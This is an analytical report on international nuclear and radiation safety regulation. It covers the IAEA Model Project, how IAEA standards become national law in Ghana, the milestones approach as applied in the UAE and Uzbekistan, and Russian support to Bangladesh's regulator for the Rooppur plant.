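The agency had allowed five years for all the Model Project milestones, but states needed an average of six years to complete the first. Barretto said the designers had "grossly underestimated" the difficulty of drafting laws and getting them through parliament. An election could bring in ministers with other priorities, and wars halted some projects. Regional managers occasionally had to start again with an entirely new group of officials.

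Mrabit and colleagues also listed overlapping responsibilities, limited independence, poor guidance documents and a shortage of money, trained people and technical services. Low budgets contributed to high staff turnover. C. Schandorf of Ghana's Radiation Protection Institute, who summarised the peer reviews' findings at Rabat, added that some countries lacked suitable buildings for the equipment the IAEA had sent them.

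These problems all arise because most governments give radiation safety a low priority. J.B. Nyobe of Cameroon told the conference that policy makers in very poor countries allocate little or nothing to it in the national budget. That can be rational in a country with few radiation sources and widespread malaria. The condition on supply can give a health minister who wants a radiotherapy machine a reason to support safety work, but it gives a finance minister much less reason to keep paying inspectors every year after the machine arrives.

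Barretto thought that the agency itself had become less strict over time about government commitment, one of the main ideas behind the project. For administrative reasons, the agency also split the original project into five regional projects in 1997 and ten in 2001, and he regretted the loss of unified management.

Barretto believed progress had plateaued by 2003, and he wanted to close the project at the end of 2004. His figures only partly support him. Progress on worker monitoring had slowed, but the share of states with regulations rose by 29 percentage points between 2001 and 2003, after rising by only 6 in the previous two years. Waste management and emergency planning also improved faster than before. At the conference, S.B. Elegba of Nigeria argued for adjusting the project and continuing it, which was at least as reasonable given the evidence.

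### What it cost

The IAEA Bulletin reported spending of more than 43.3 million dollars on project activities and equipment across 16 projects, or about 476,000 dollars for each of 91 states. If about 60 percent of the 87 assessed states completed the first Model Project milestone, that is roughly 52 states (by coincidence the same number as in the first phase), at a cost of about 830,000 dollars each. The cost is about 900,000 dollars each for the 48 states that met the essentials for both laws and workers, which is the Bulletin's firmer count.

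These sums are small for a legal framework and a functioning regulator, and they certainly understate the full cost. The Bulletin's total excludes other regional and national projects that it says supported the same aims. Spending on those projects was probably substantial, because the agency's yearly spending on radiation protection doubled from 3.5 million dollars before 1994 to 7 million by 1998. The total also omits what governments paid for salaries, offices and laboratories. Nobody seems to have added up those costs, although they are the ones that continue indefinitely.

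The number of successes needs correcting too. States that joined in January 2001, such as Hungary, Portugal and Singapore, generally seemed to have more developed systems already, and Mrabit and colleagues report that the project concentrated on the last three milestones in these states. Some of them would have counted as successes on the first milestone without any help, so the project spent more than 830,000 dollars for each state it actually changed.

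Even so, the Model Project compares well with the previous decade, when advice and equipment came with few conditions and 52 countries were left without adequate systems. Most of those countries then passed laws and established regulators within about eight years. Because spending also doubled, this progress cannot be credited to the Conditions for Assistance alone. Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also had another reason to act, as they were preparing to join the European Union, which has its own binding radiation protection rules.

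### After 2004

The agency's internal oversight office evaluated the project in July 2004 and found "clear, measurable, sustainable success". "Clear" and "measurable" are fair, but "sustainable" was premature because the project was still running. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Cooperation in Nuclear, Radiation, Transport Safety* (2004), a paper for the Board, quoted the evaluation's finding and accepted that future projects needed a clearly defined end-point.

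In place of one large project, the paper proposed national and regional projects in each region, based on states' requests and on the needs the agency had identified. This partly restored the old system, in which the agency waited for states to ask. The new projects would encourage states to assess themselves, train regulatory staff and exchange experience with their neighbours. The agency also planned to add requirements from the Code of Conduct.

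Work of this kind has continued ever since. In 2016, African states in a regional project used an IAEA self-assessment method to plan improvements to their regulators. In 2018, the agency published *Establishing the Infrastructure for Radiation Safety*, a safety guide for countries building that infrastructure. The IAEA's online list, *Technical Cooperation Projects*, includes two regional projects approved in January 2024, one on disused sources and radioactive waste in Asia and the Pacific and one on radiation protection training in Europe. By July 2026, a project covering several regions, on controlling radioactive sources throughout their lives, had reached its third phase. In its letter on the *Interregional Basic Training Course on the Development of Safety Assessment* (2026), the agency was then inviting states to a course in Kuala Lumpur on the safe storage of disused sources.

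The profiles are now kept in RASIMS, but it is unclear whether the agency still uses the grades from 0 to 3. Mrabit and colleagues wrote that the agency was still validating the method, and Mroz and colleagues do not mention it. There seem to be no recent public figures comparable with those of June 2004. Confidentiality may be one reason, since the 2004 Board paper said the agency would have to take it into account when using the profiles. An outsider therefore cannot easily check whether the 48 states that met the essential requirements in 2004 still do, or how many of the other 39 now do.

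## How IAEA safety standards became national law

The Model Project measured states against IAEA safety standards, which do not bind states in general. Two legal steps turn those standards into rules that a hospital must obey. First, a government accepts them for assisted projects by signing an agreement with the IAEA. Then its parliament passes a law that covers everyone else. Most IAEA members have taken the first step, which requires little more than a signature. The second can take decades, and Ghana had not finished it by March 2026.

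### What a recipient signs

The Statute lets the agency apply its safety standards to operations it assists, but the recipient government still has to accept them. Under the IAEA's *Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (1979), the agency and the government must conclude an agreement before any assistance arrives, whoever pays for it. The standard text is the IAEA's *Revised Supplementary Agreement Concerning the Provision of Technical Assistance*, which has seven short articles. In Article II, the government promises that it "shall apply to the operations making use of the technical assistance" the agency's safety standards. The IAEA (2024) listed 146 states with such an agreement in November 2024, including Ghana, whose agreement dates from January 1989.

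Article II covers the standards as the agency may revise them "from time to time", so a state also accepts future versions. Ghana signed before the 1996 Basic Safety Standards existed, and its obligation changed without a new signature both when the agency issued them and when it replaced them in 2011.

The promise is much narrower in another respect, because it follows the Statute in covering only assisted operations. The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* leaves states to decide whether to adopt its principles for anything else. Mrabit and colleagues therefore put it too broadly when they described the Basic Safety Standards as binding for countries that receive assistance. A cobalt machine that a Ghanaian hospital buys directly from a manufacturer, for example, falls outside both the agreement and the Conditions for Assistance.

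The agency's first safety rules, *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (1960), gave it a fairly active role after delivery. The state had to report each year on excessive doses to workers and on radioactive waste, and notify the agency of any major incident within 48 hours. The agency could inspect the more hazardous operations up to twice a year. A 1960s IAEA agreement for a project in Hong Kong included some of these reporting duties. The IAEA revised the rules in 1976, and the standard agreement now refers to that version instead of listing the duties.

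### What happens on a breach

The agreement has no penalty for breaking the safety promise. If negotiation fails, either side can take a dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. By then the state owns the equipment, because ownership passes when the goods leave customs. The government also takes on "full and exclusive responsibility" for using, storing and disposing of them.

The sanctions, set out in the IAEA's Statute, are suspending assistance and taking equipment back. Article XII describes the steps that lead to them. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach, and must report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not act, the Board may impose the sanctions. The General Conference can also suspend a persistent violator's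 membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

This procedure also covers safety breaches, but it is far better suited to cases where material is diverted to weapons. The Board seems very unlikely to report a hospital's missing dose records to the Security Council, or to take a cancer treatment machine away from patients to punish their government. There seems to be no published case of it doing either over safety. The agency has most of its influence before delivery, when it can withhold a source under the Conditions for Assistance.

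### From standard to statute

Even a state that intends to keep its agreement with the IAEA needs a national law. In many countries, an agreement of this kind places no duty on a private clinic until parliament legislates. The IAEA cannot fine or close the clinic, and an inspector can do so only with a power that a domestic court will recognise.

The standards come in three levels, and not all of them belong in a statute. The top level, the safety fundamentals, consists of ten principles. The safety requirements come next, defined by the IAEA (2018) as what "must be fulfilled to ensure safety", and the safety guides recommend ways of meeting them. The rule that a country should have an independent regulator appears at all three levels. The IAEA's safety guide *GSG-13 Functions and Processes of the Regulatory Body for Safety* traces this rule to the second principle and the requirements that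 elaborate on that principle, and advises regulators on how to do their work.

States mostly write the requirements into national law. A typical act of parliament creates the regulator, gives it powers and bans unlicensed use of radiation. Dose limits and technical conditions usually go into regulations made under the act, because amending an act each time the science changes would be too slow. The guides usually go into the regulator's guidance and inspectors' checklists. The 1960 rules made a similar distinction. A state had to comply with the agency's basic standards, but only had to "endeavour" to follow its codes of practice. It could also use its own standards if the agency judged them consistent and equally effective.

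The agency helps with each stage. According to the IAEA Bulletin, agency staff on the Model Project were supposed to work "shoulder-to-shoulder" with national officials to draft legislation, brief ministers and members of parliament, and carry out training inspections. The agency also distributed standard licensing and inspection forms, and published guidance that left room for national legal traditions. It still offers model provisions and drafting workshops. Mroz and colleagues add that experts can review a country's laws, regulations and regulatory guides against the IAEA's standards. Like the advisory teams of the 1980s, these experts can only recommend changes.

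The agency writes the standard, supplies the model text and later assesses the resulting law against the same standard. A law that follows the model closely will therefore be assessed favorably even if nobody applies it.

### Ghana's regulator

Ghana began using radioisotopes in 1952 but had no Radiation Protection Board until 1993 (Boadu, Emi-Reynolds et al., 2016, *Radiation Protection, Safety and Security Issues in Ghana*). For the first four years of its agreement with the IAEA, the country had promised to apply the standards but did not yet have the board to license and inspect users. Ghana took part in the Model Project in the 1990s.

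The Radiation Protection Board had a structural problem much like the one in Brazil. It worked within the Ghana Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear technology and ran the country's research reactor, so the board's inspectors were checking their own employer's work. GhanaWeb reported that an act of 2000 still listed supervising radiation safety among the commission's functions, to be carried out through the board.

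Separating the two took some time. Ghana's government introduced a bill in June 2014 but withdrew it because of problems with the text, according to GhanaWeb's *Nuclear energy gets legal backing*. Parliament passed the Nuclear Regulatory Authority Act in 2015, and it came into force on 14 August that year. At a later ceremony, an official thanked IAEA consultants, among many others, for their part in the work.

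The Act closely matches the IAEA's requirements in at least three places. The first is its purpose, which is to protect "persons and the environment against the harmful effects of radiation hazards", according to the text published by the legal database judy.legal (2015). This is nearly the IAEA's own definition of safety.

The second is coverage. The IAEA's requirements call for a licence or similar authorisation for every activity unless it is exempt or notification alone is enough. The Act applies to the production, possession, use and import of radiation sources throughout Ghana's jurisdiction, so it covers a cobalt machine that a hospital buys for itself, which the 1989 agreement does not.

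The IAEA requires a regulator to be independent of bodies whose interests could unduly influence its decisions. Ghana's Act moved regulation to a new authority and left the promotion of nuclear energy with the commission. According to the IAEA's *INIR Mission to Ghana* (2017), the report of a team that examined Ghana's preparations for nuclear power, the Act covers security, safeguards and liability for nuclear damage as well as radiation safety.

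Ghana's new Nuclear Regulatory Authority started work quickly. According to Business & Financial Times' *The role of a nuclear regulatory authority in national dev't*, its first staff transferred on 11 January 2016 and its governing board was inaugurated three days later. The authority says all 54 of its initial staff came from the atomic energy commission, and it later reported a staff of 88. The regulator was legally separate from the commission from the start, but its inspectors would be judging the work of recent colleagues. That was probably unavoidable, since few other employers in Ghana would have had people who could do the job.

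In late 2024 a team of foreign regulators spent ten days reviewing the authority at Ghana's request. Engineering News' *IAEA experts commend Ghana for its commitment to nuclear safety* reported that the team found the government was providing staff and money in line with the scale of the country's current programmes, which include hospitals, industry and a research reactor, but no power plant. The team also urged the government to protect the authority's independence (IAEA, 2024). This may be routine advice, but it suggests that the reviewers did not think the Act alone guaranteed that independence.

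Graphic Online's *EU's nuclear safety cooperation project in Ghana ends* describes a six-year EU-funded project to help the authority. The project contributed to a national safety policy and to preparations for the 2024 review, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *EU backs Ghana's nuclear safety readiness*. The regulations on choosing a site and on licensing, designing and building a plant were still under review. Now that the project has ended, Ghana will have to fund similar work itself or look for another donor.

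Those regulations are the weak point. The 2017 mission had found the authority developing new regulations and reviewing old ones. Nine years later, *Nuclear regulatory gap threatens Ghana programme* (Oppong-Ansah, 2026) reported that Parliament had passed no nuclear regulatory instruments in nearly a decade, although licensing and enforcement under the Act depend on them. The delay seems more likely to lie with the officials who have to draft, agree on and submit the regulations than with Parliament. Under Ghana's constitution, regulations take effect 21 sitting days after being laid before Parliament, unless two-thirds of its members vote to annul them.

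If the older regulations still apply, the authority can hold an X-ray clinic to them, but they would be much less useful for judging an application to build a power reactor, which Ghana is preparing for.

### Do copied laws stay on paper?

Ghana's experience gives some support to the sceptical view that a government can adopt international wording, collect the assistance and leave the law unused. So does the Model Project, in which enforcement lagged far behind legislation. In 1999, four of the five East Asian participants had a radiation law in effect, but only one of the five had regulations in effect, and two had a working system for licensing and inspection.

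The agency usually replies that law has to come first. The 1999 Bulletin article argued that enforcement is impossible until a country has clearly defined who is responsible for what. This is plainly right for enforcement, because the measures that Mroz and colleagues list all need a basis in law. They range from orders to correct a fault or stop work, through civil penalties, to criminal prosecution.

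The reply goes too far as a claim about safety in general. In 1999, three of the nine West Asian participants had a law in effect, but six were already monitoring the radiation doses of individual workers. A hospital can hand out dose badges without a law, and the badges protect people while one is being drafted. Without a law, though, it is hard to make a reluctant owner pay for them.

The sceptics are also too quick to dismiss incomplete laws. Ghana's Act took the inspectors out of the organisation that ran the reactor, and the authority's staff grew by more than half. Rather than pretending to regulate, the government seems to have finished the steps with a clear end, such as passing an act and appointing a board, and then got stuck on the slow technical work that follows. That gives donors a reason to keep paying for drafting after the act has passed. The number of inspections the authority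 makes each year and how often it suspends a licence would be better tests than the law's text or the number of staff.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Governments have also tried to bind each other directly through the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996 that covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Its parties must have safety legislation, a licensing system and a regulator with adequate powers, and must keep the regulator's work effectively separate from the promotion of nuclear energy. Much of this repeats principles that the IAEA had already published as advice. A paper for the IAEA's General Conference discussed the convention separately from the agency's own "non-binding international safety standards" (IAEA, 1996).

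Each party to the convention writes a report on how it meets its obligations, and the other parties read it, send questions and discuss it at a review meeting, normally every three years. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they consult at a meeting of the parties. The convention has no inspectors or penalties, and the debates are confidential, so a government that performs badly is embarrassed mainly in front of other governments' nuclear officials. This can still have some effect, because those officials meet again three years later and can ask what has changed.

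Ghana joined the convention in 2011, when its regulator was still part of the atomic energy commission (Government of Ghana, 2022). Joining was fairly easy because Ghana had no power plant. Since it was planning one, it chose to report on Articles 6 to 19, which contain the main safety obligations (Government of Ghana, 2017). The 2015 Act lists carrying out Ghana's international obligations among its purposes, so the convention may have helped bring about the separate authority. But a country that wants to buy a reactor needs a credible regulator anyway, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives.

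The agreement that Ghana signed in 1989 gives outsiders more leverage than the convention does, because the IAEA can refuse to supply the next radioactive source, while the other parties to the convention have nothing to withhold. But if Ghana buys a power reactor from a foreign company, the convention will apply to the whole plant, and the agreement only to the parts of the project that the IAEA assists.

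## The milestones approach and the United Arab Emirates

Ghana is a newcomer state, meaning one that is planning or building its first nuclear power plant. Nuclear News' *IAEA’s updated Milestones for nuclear-curious nations include a focus on SMRs* (2024) put the number of such states at around 30. The IAEA's guide for them, called the milestones approach, sets out what a country should have ready before it commits to nuclear power, before it contracts for a reactor and before it starts the reactor up.

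These three milestones are unrelated to the five in the Model Project, and they cover a much bigger task. The Model Project helped governments control hospital machines and industrial sources, whereas a nuclear power plant commits a country for about 100 years, from construction to waste disposal. The current edition of the guide is the IAEA's *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024).

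### Three phases and 19 issues

In Phase 1, a government studies whether it wants nuclear power. In Phase 2, it passes laws, sets up organisations and prepares to buy. Phase 3 runs from the contract through construction and testing. A milestone marks the completion of a phase's tasks and has no deadline, although in the IAEA's experience the three phases together take at least 10 to 15 years for large reactors.

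| Phase | Milestone at the end | Where the regulator should be by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the decision | Ready to make an informed commitment | The government has a plan for a nuclear power regulator and has identified its likely senior managers. Any existing radiation regulator has given advice. |
| 2. Preparing to contract and build | Ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract | It can approve sites, assess reactor designs, oversee construction and enforce its rules. |
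| 3. Building the first plant | Ready to operate | It has licensed and inspected construction and checked the operators' training. It can oversee a working plant and play its part in an emergency. |

The second milestone is probably the hardest for a new regulator, because it has to write many of its rules before there is anything to inspect. Rules on siting, design and construction should go into the bidding documents or the contract negotiations. If the regulator writes them later, the chosen reactor may not comply and may need expensive changes. The IAEA therefore advises regulators to start with the rules that could affect the choice of reactor.

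A regulator can save time by borrowing rules from the country that sells the reactor, because the supplier already knows them and that country's regulator can explain how it applied them. But the IAEA says the buyer's regulator must fully understand the borrowed rules and have the competence to apply them, which a newcomer lacks.

In each phase, the country has tasks under 19 issues. Six concern institutions and people: the national position, management, the legal framework, the regulatory framework, human resources and stakeholder engagement. Three concern money and industry: funding and financing, industrial involvement, and procurement. Seven deal with hazards: nuclear safety, radiation protection, emergency preparedness, nuclear security, safeguards, environmental protection and radioactive waste. The remaining three are the site, the fuel cycle and the electrical grid.

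The grid is one issue that can rule out a reactor, however good a country's nuclear laws are. If one reactor supplies more than about 10 percent of a grid's capacity, its sudden shutdown can destabilise the whole system. By that rule of thumb, a 1,400-megawatt reactor needs a grid of at least 14,000 megawatts, which many newcomer states do not have.

The IAEA does not rank the 19 issues, and calls all of them important. This understates the importance of the regulator, which is central to one issue and has duties under several others, from radiation protection to safeguards. A government that judged its readiness by counting the issues it had addressed could have 18 in good order and still be unfit to run a reactor. The IAEA does single out regulation by acknowledging that in some countries, which it does not name, the regulator has lagged behind the rest of the programme.

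The IAEA recommends a coordinating body drawn from ministries, utilities and other organisations. In Phase 1, this body writes a report on all 19 issues, and the report has to acknowledge that a large release of radiation is possible. The existing radiation regulator should take part while keeping its full independence. That may be awkward, because one of the coordinating body's jobs in Phase 2 is "maintaining momentum", and a regulator sometimes has to slow the work down.

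### What has changed since 2007

The first edition, in 2007, assumed that a country would invite competing bids. The 2015 edition added purchases from a single supplier and deals between governments, which is how Bangladesh and Türkiye bought their first plants from Russia. It also included lessons from the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident and from the IAEA's early review missions. Deals between governments make it harder to do the work in order, because a president can choose a supplier before the country has a regulator to consult.

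The 2024 edition draws on 19 more review missions and on the experience of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Belarus, the first two newcomers to start their reactors after following the approach. It also has an annex on small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories.

Small reactors make access to nuclear power easier. They need less money at the start and suit smaller grids, and in some countries private investors have started the discussion about nuclear power. But they reduce the safety work much less. Emergency plans may cover a smaller area, and the IAEA expects that the operator may need fewer staff but that the regulator probably will not, because it needs the same range of skills for a small reactor as for a large one. Faster construction also gives the regulator less time to learn, which is worrying because some regulators have already fallen behind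 on slower projects.

### The order of the safety work

The IAEA's companion safety guide, *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme*, divides the safety work into 197 actions and assigns each to a phase. It assumes the country starts with neither a regulator nor an operator. The government should identify the regulator's likely senior managers in Phase 1, so they can begin learning the job before the country has decided to go ahead. Early in Phase 2, the government sets up the regulator and appoints those managers. They choose an approach to regulation and then issue the rules needed for bidding.

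A regulator's approach largely determines whom it has to hire. It can write detailed technical rules, which take a lot of work to draft and update, and check that the operator follows them. Or it can set safety goals and let the operator decide how to meet them. This requires fewer rules but better staff, who must judge whether an unfamiliar solution is good enough. A new regulator usually has too few people for either approach, so it needs outside experts or another country's rules.

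According to the safety guide, Phase 1 takes one to three years on average, Phase 2 takes three to seven and Phase 3 takes seven to ten. The total is 11 to 20 years, longer than the 10 to 15 years the guide gives for "optimum conditions". A government that announces a reactor within ten years is planning to finish faster than the guide expects even under those conditions.

The safety guide is one of the IAEA's safety standards and reflects an international consensus. The milestones guide is expert opinion, and the IAEA states that its recommendations do not rest on a consensus of all member states. Neither guide binds a state that buys its reactor commercially, except in any parts of the work that the IAEA assists.

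### The review missions

A state can ask the IAEA to check its progress through an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR). The state first evaluates itself on the 19 issues. A team of IAEA staff and foreign experts then reads the evaluation, interviews officials for about a week and writes recommendations, suggestions and a list of good practices. According to the IAEA, a state that requests a mission commits to the whole process, including a follow-up mission 18 to 30 months later.

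The IAEA's *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR) Missions* (2015) counted fourteen missions and follow-ups in ten countries between 2009 and 2014. The state keeps a good deal of control over each mission. It chooses when to invite the team, comments on the recommendations before they are final, and decides whether to act on them. The agency publishes the report 90 days after delivering it, unless the state objects in writing.

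### The UAE buys first

The UAE published its nuclear policy in April 2008. A federal law of September 2009 created the regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR). About three months later, in December 2009, the government's nuclear company chose a consortium led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation to build four 1,400-megawatt reactors at Barakah, in the emirate of Abu Dhabi.

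The UAE went from policy to contract in about 20 months, while even the shortest averages in the safety guide allow four years for Phases 1 and 2. FANR did not exist for most of those 20 months, so it could hardly have written the design rules that are supposed to guide the bidding.

The review missions came late as well. A Phase 2 mission is supposed to check whether a country is ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract. The UAE requested its mission in October 2010, and it took place from 16 to 23 January 2011 (IAEA (2011)), more than a year after the country had chosen the Korean consortium. The 12-member team still found that the UAE was following the milestones approach, according to ANTARA News' *IAEA review finds UAE nuclear power programme progressing well*. That finding was generous given the order of events, but the visit was still useful because construction had not started.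 The team also praised the regulators and the utility for cooperating without compromising the regulators' independence.

FANR caught up mainly by hiring experienced foreigners. Its first director general, William Travers, had been the most senior career official at the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In December 2011, a different IAEA team, sent to review FANR, said it was "impressed by the speed" with which the UAE had set up the regulator (IAEA (2011)). FANR licensed construction of the first two reactors in July 2012, less than three years after its creation.

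The UAE's ties with South Korea made FANR's review of the Barakah reactors much easier. The reactors are based on two at Shin-Kori that the Korean regulator had already assessed, so FANR could use that assessment and concentrate on what was different at Barakah. The IAEA says newcomers will benefit in this way from proven designs and a more experienced regulator. In 2012, however, the design was not yet fully proven. The Shin-Kori reactors were still under construction, so the Korean regulator could share its review of the design but had no experience of the reactor in operation.

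Few newcomers could copy this method. The UAE could pay for consultants and senior staff from abroad, and the seller's own regulator had done much of the groundwork. The method also left the country dependent on outsiders for a long time. Another foreign director general, Christer Viktorsson, took over in 2015 and still led FANR when it licensed the first reactor to operate in 2020.

### A finished reactor waits for its licence

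Construction of the four reactors began at intervals between July 2012 and September 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *UAE enhances nuclear emergency preparedness*. The reactors were then expected to start up in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *UAE 'strong' on nuclear security, says IAEA*. The first reactor missed that date. A ceremony marked its completion in March 2018, but in May the operating company, Nawah, said it did not expect to load fuel until the end of 2019 or early 2020.

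The IAEA's next mission arrived on 24 June 2018 to examine whether the UAE was ready to operate a plant. It was the first such mission, known as Phase 3, to any country. World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes UAE nuclear infrastructure review* (2018) reported that the mission made ten recommendations and seven suggestions and identified seven good practices. One good practice was FANR's request that the operator write a report on its readiness.

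The most urgent recommendation concerned the operator, Nawah. According to the IAEA's *Report of the INIR Phase 3 Mission to the UAE* (2018), Nawah still had to finish its operating procedures, train and certify all its key staff, and make adequate arrangements for maintenance before operations began. The National reported that the team wanted the government to approve a radioactive waste policy that had been in draft since 2016. The team also suggested a research programme to help sustain nuclear power in the long term. A deputy head of FANR said the UAE would carry out all the recommendations before the reactor started.

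FANR issued the operating licence in February 2020. The reactor started up that August and entered commercial operation in April 2021, 13 years after the policy. The fourth reactor entered commercial operation in September 2024.

The UAE took thirteen years, which is within the IAEA's usual range, but it divided the time very differently. It spent less than two years on the first two phases and more than eleven on the third, for which the safety guide gives an average of seven to ten. Starting training and regulation earlier might have shortened the wait at the end, although construction delays caused part of it.

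The wait is also the best evidence that the UAE took its regulator seriously. For nearly two years, the country had a finished reactor that earned nothing. The government could afford that, but a poorer country repaying a construction loan would be under much more pressure to load the fuel.

### Newcomers with less money

Uzbekistan, a much poorer country, decided to develop nuclear power in 2018 and hosted a Phase 2 mission in 2021. The follow-up was due within 30 months. It began in June 2026, about five years after the main mission, according to Interfax's *IAEA mission begins assessing development of Uzbekistan's nuclear infrastructure* (2026). That month, Director General Grossi attended the ceremony where workers poured the first concrete for a reactor, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

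The follow-up team was thus checking how Uzbekistan had responded to a Phase 2 review when the country was already well into Phase 3. Uzbekistan may have dealt with most of the recommendations by then, but its programme had also changed since 2021. The current plan combines two large reactors with two small ones, which were added only in 2024. The regulator must therefore assess two designs, and the original mission had not considered the regulator's readiness for the small one.

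The experts on the follow-up team came from Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Jordan and Turkey, according to Interfax. The Dominican Republic and Jordan have no nuclear power plant. Reviewers from such countries may understand a newcomer's problems well, but they cannot draw on national experience of licensing a power reactor.

Ghana's nuclear regulations were still unfinished in March 2026, and its case shows more clearly what happens when a recommendation needs years of paid technical work. The UAE's regulator, FANR, could hire the people it needed, while Ghana's has relied partly on a donor. Ghana has not started building, so the unfinished regulations have probably delayed its nuclear programme rather than made it less safe. If Ghana signed a contract now, it would be in a worse position than the UAE was in 2009, because it would have the same shortage of rules and much less money to fix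 it.

The IAEA's public praise does not distinguish these cases very well. Its teams found a "strong commitment" in Niger, one of the world's poorest countries (Power Technology), and notable progress in El Salvador (Dalton, 2026, *IAEA Completes First INIR Mission In Central America*). Both statements may be true, but a reader who wants to know whether a country could regulate a reactor has to look at the recommendations and what the government did about them.

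### When construction runs ahead

It is hard to show that a mission has ever made a government slow down. The UAE is the most likely example, but Nawah announced the delay in loading fuel several weeks before the 2018 team arrived, so the mission can at most have supported a decision the country had already made. Uzbekistan started building around the time of its follow-up mission. Vietnam hosted missions and then cancelled its first plants in 2016, but mainly because of their cost.

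A mission could still influence decisions inside a government. Officials worried about the schedule can cite a foreign team's recommendation when arguing with their own ministers, and a government might postpone a contract after seeing a critical draft. Outsiders would have trouble detecting such influence, especially if the government kept the report private.

If a country starts building a reactor before its regulator is ready, the IAEA can do little more than repeat its recommendations and offer more help. The Conditions for Assistance give it no leverage over a reactor bought from a commercial supplier. It could stop training the regulator's staff, but that would make the problem worse. The agency is also in an awkward position because its Statute requires it to promote nuclear energy. Grossi's presence at the ceremony in Uzbekistan made it harder for the agency to suggest afterwards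 that construction had begun too soon.

Lenders and reactor sellers have more leverage than the IAEA. The IAEA says a competent regulator matters to financial institutions, and it suggests that suppliers use its guide to judge whether a buyer is ready. Lenders and sellers are best placed to insist on a competent regulator before they sign, because a bank that has paid for half a reactor needs the plant to start earning, as does a seller that finances its own exports.

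After that, the main check is the national operating licence. It worked in the UAE because Nawah could not legally load fuel without FANR's approval, and FANR had the staff to judge the application. A country that builds a plant faster than it develops its regulator may have the same law, but the regulator will find it much harder to refuse a licence.

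## Reactor sellers that train the buyer's regulator

A lender or a reactor seller can insist on a competent regulator before signing a contract, but that check is weaker when one government is both lender and seller. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, supplied the first nuclear plants of Bangladesh and Türkiye, and the Russian state has financed both. In Bangladesh, Russia's nuclear regulator also agreed to help build up the authority that would license the reactors.

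### Rooppur

Rosatom agreed in February 2011 to build two reactors at Rooppur, Bangladesh, and the Russian and Bangladeshi governments signed an agreement that November. In 2013, Russia agreed to lend $500 million for site surveys, project development and staff training, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Bangladesh*. The main contract, worth $12.65 billion, followed in December 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *Rooppur protocol signed on physical protection scope*. Energy Daily reports that a Russian loan covers 90 percent of the project's cost. Soha's *Nhà máy điện hạt nhân của Bangladesh mang lại bước đột phá* (2026) (in Vietnamese) puts Russian lending at $11.9 billion, roughly the sum of the two loans.

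The Bangladesh Atomic Energy Commission owns the plant and a state company operates it, so Bangladesh owes the money whether or not the reactors run.

A 2012 act created the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority (BAERA). Before 2013, including when the country chose Rosatom, the atomic energy commission was the regulator. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Bangladesh* (2022) gives the fullest account of BAERA's dealings with Russia. It reports on a peer review by 15 foreign regulators, none of them Russian, and six IAEA staff.

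The report describes two arrangements. Bangladesh's science ministry has an agreement with Rostechnadzor, the Russian regulator, to cooperate on regulation, technical support and staff development. BAERA has a framework contract with VO Safety, Rostechnadzor's technical support company, which covers design review, inspections and training. VO Safety's experts also support BAERA's resident inspectors at the site.

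The contract matters most for the safety analysis, the applicant's written case that the plant can withstand accidents. Rooppur's analysis follows Russian requirements. The atomic energy commission checks it for the owner. BAERA's staff then review it with help from universities and other Bangladeshi bodies, and send their results to VO Safety for an independent assessment. VO Safety is independent of Rosatom as a company, but both belong to the Russian state, and VO Safety is judging a Russian design that follows Russian rules.

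BAERA had few rules of its own to use instead. The national safety rules dated from 1997, and ten years after the act BAERA had enacted no regulations in line with current IAEA standards. The old rules let it fill gaps with other countries' rules, mostly the supplier's, so its delay in writing regulations made it more dependent on Russian ones.

### Who trained whom

Bangladesh's nuclear regulator, BAERA, worked out its staffing needs with the Russian and Indian regulators and with IAEA missions. Rosatom Newsletter's *Best Staff for Flagship Power Station* reported that a fourth group of BAERA inspectors had trained at Novovoronezh, the Russian plant on which Rooppur's design is based. The inspectors also visited Rosatom's fuel and engineering divisions and the Russian regulator, Rostechnadzor. There seems to be no public total for the inspectors trained in Russia. In late 2022, BAERA had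 filled 147 of its 164 approved posts.

Rosatom's academy also prepared 48 of the plant's operating staff for BAERA's licensing examination, according to Atom Media's *Pre-licensing training of the personnel for operation of Rooppur NPP*. Rosatom therefore trained both the licence applicants and some of the regulator's staff.

BAERA gets about 60 percent of its money from licence fees and the rest from the Bangladeshi government, so Russia does not simply pay for it. The government also runs a separate project to build up BAERA's capacity. At least on paper, BAERA is VO Safety's customer and can demand better work or go elsewhere.

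To avoid conflicts of interest, BAERA bought expert services for Rooppur only from Russia's regulator, that regulator's support company and the regulators of other countries. This excludes private consultants who may also work for the plant, but it treats the Russian regulator as having no stake in a Russian sale.

A meeting in June 2016 casts doubt on that assumption. The project's coordinating committee met straight after a ceremony at which BAERA handed over the licence for preliminary site work. Rostechnadzor's deputy chairman attended, along with a deputy head of Rosatom and the president of its engineering company, according to World Nuclear News' *Bangladesh moves forward with Rooppur*. He may have been there only to discuss help for BAERA. Still, a regulator who sits with the sellers on a committee for getting a plant built is a questionable choice of independent reviewer.

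### Where BAERA's independence was tested

The peer review's main finding on independence was about Bangladesh's government, not Russia's. BAERA reported to the science ministry, which was also responsible for delivering Rooppur. The reviewers said this did not meet the IAEA's requirement that regulators make decisions independently, and recommended measures to remove any potential for interference.

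The ministry's double role was still awkward in March 2026. Its secretary told The Business Standard (*Rooppur Nuclear Power Plant slated for June grid integration*) that the first reactor would be ready for fuel by 27 March, and that the date of the loading ceremony depended on foreign guests' schedules. BAERA had apparently not yet issued the operating licence. A regulator that answers to the ministry planning the ceremony would find it hard to ask for another month.

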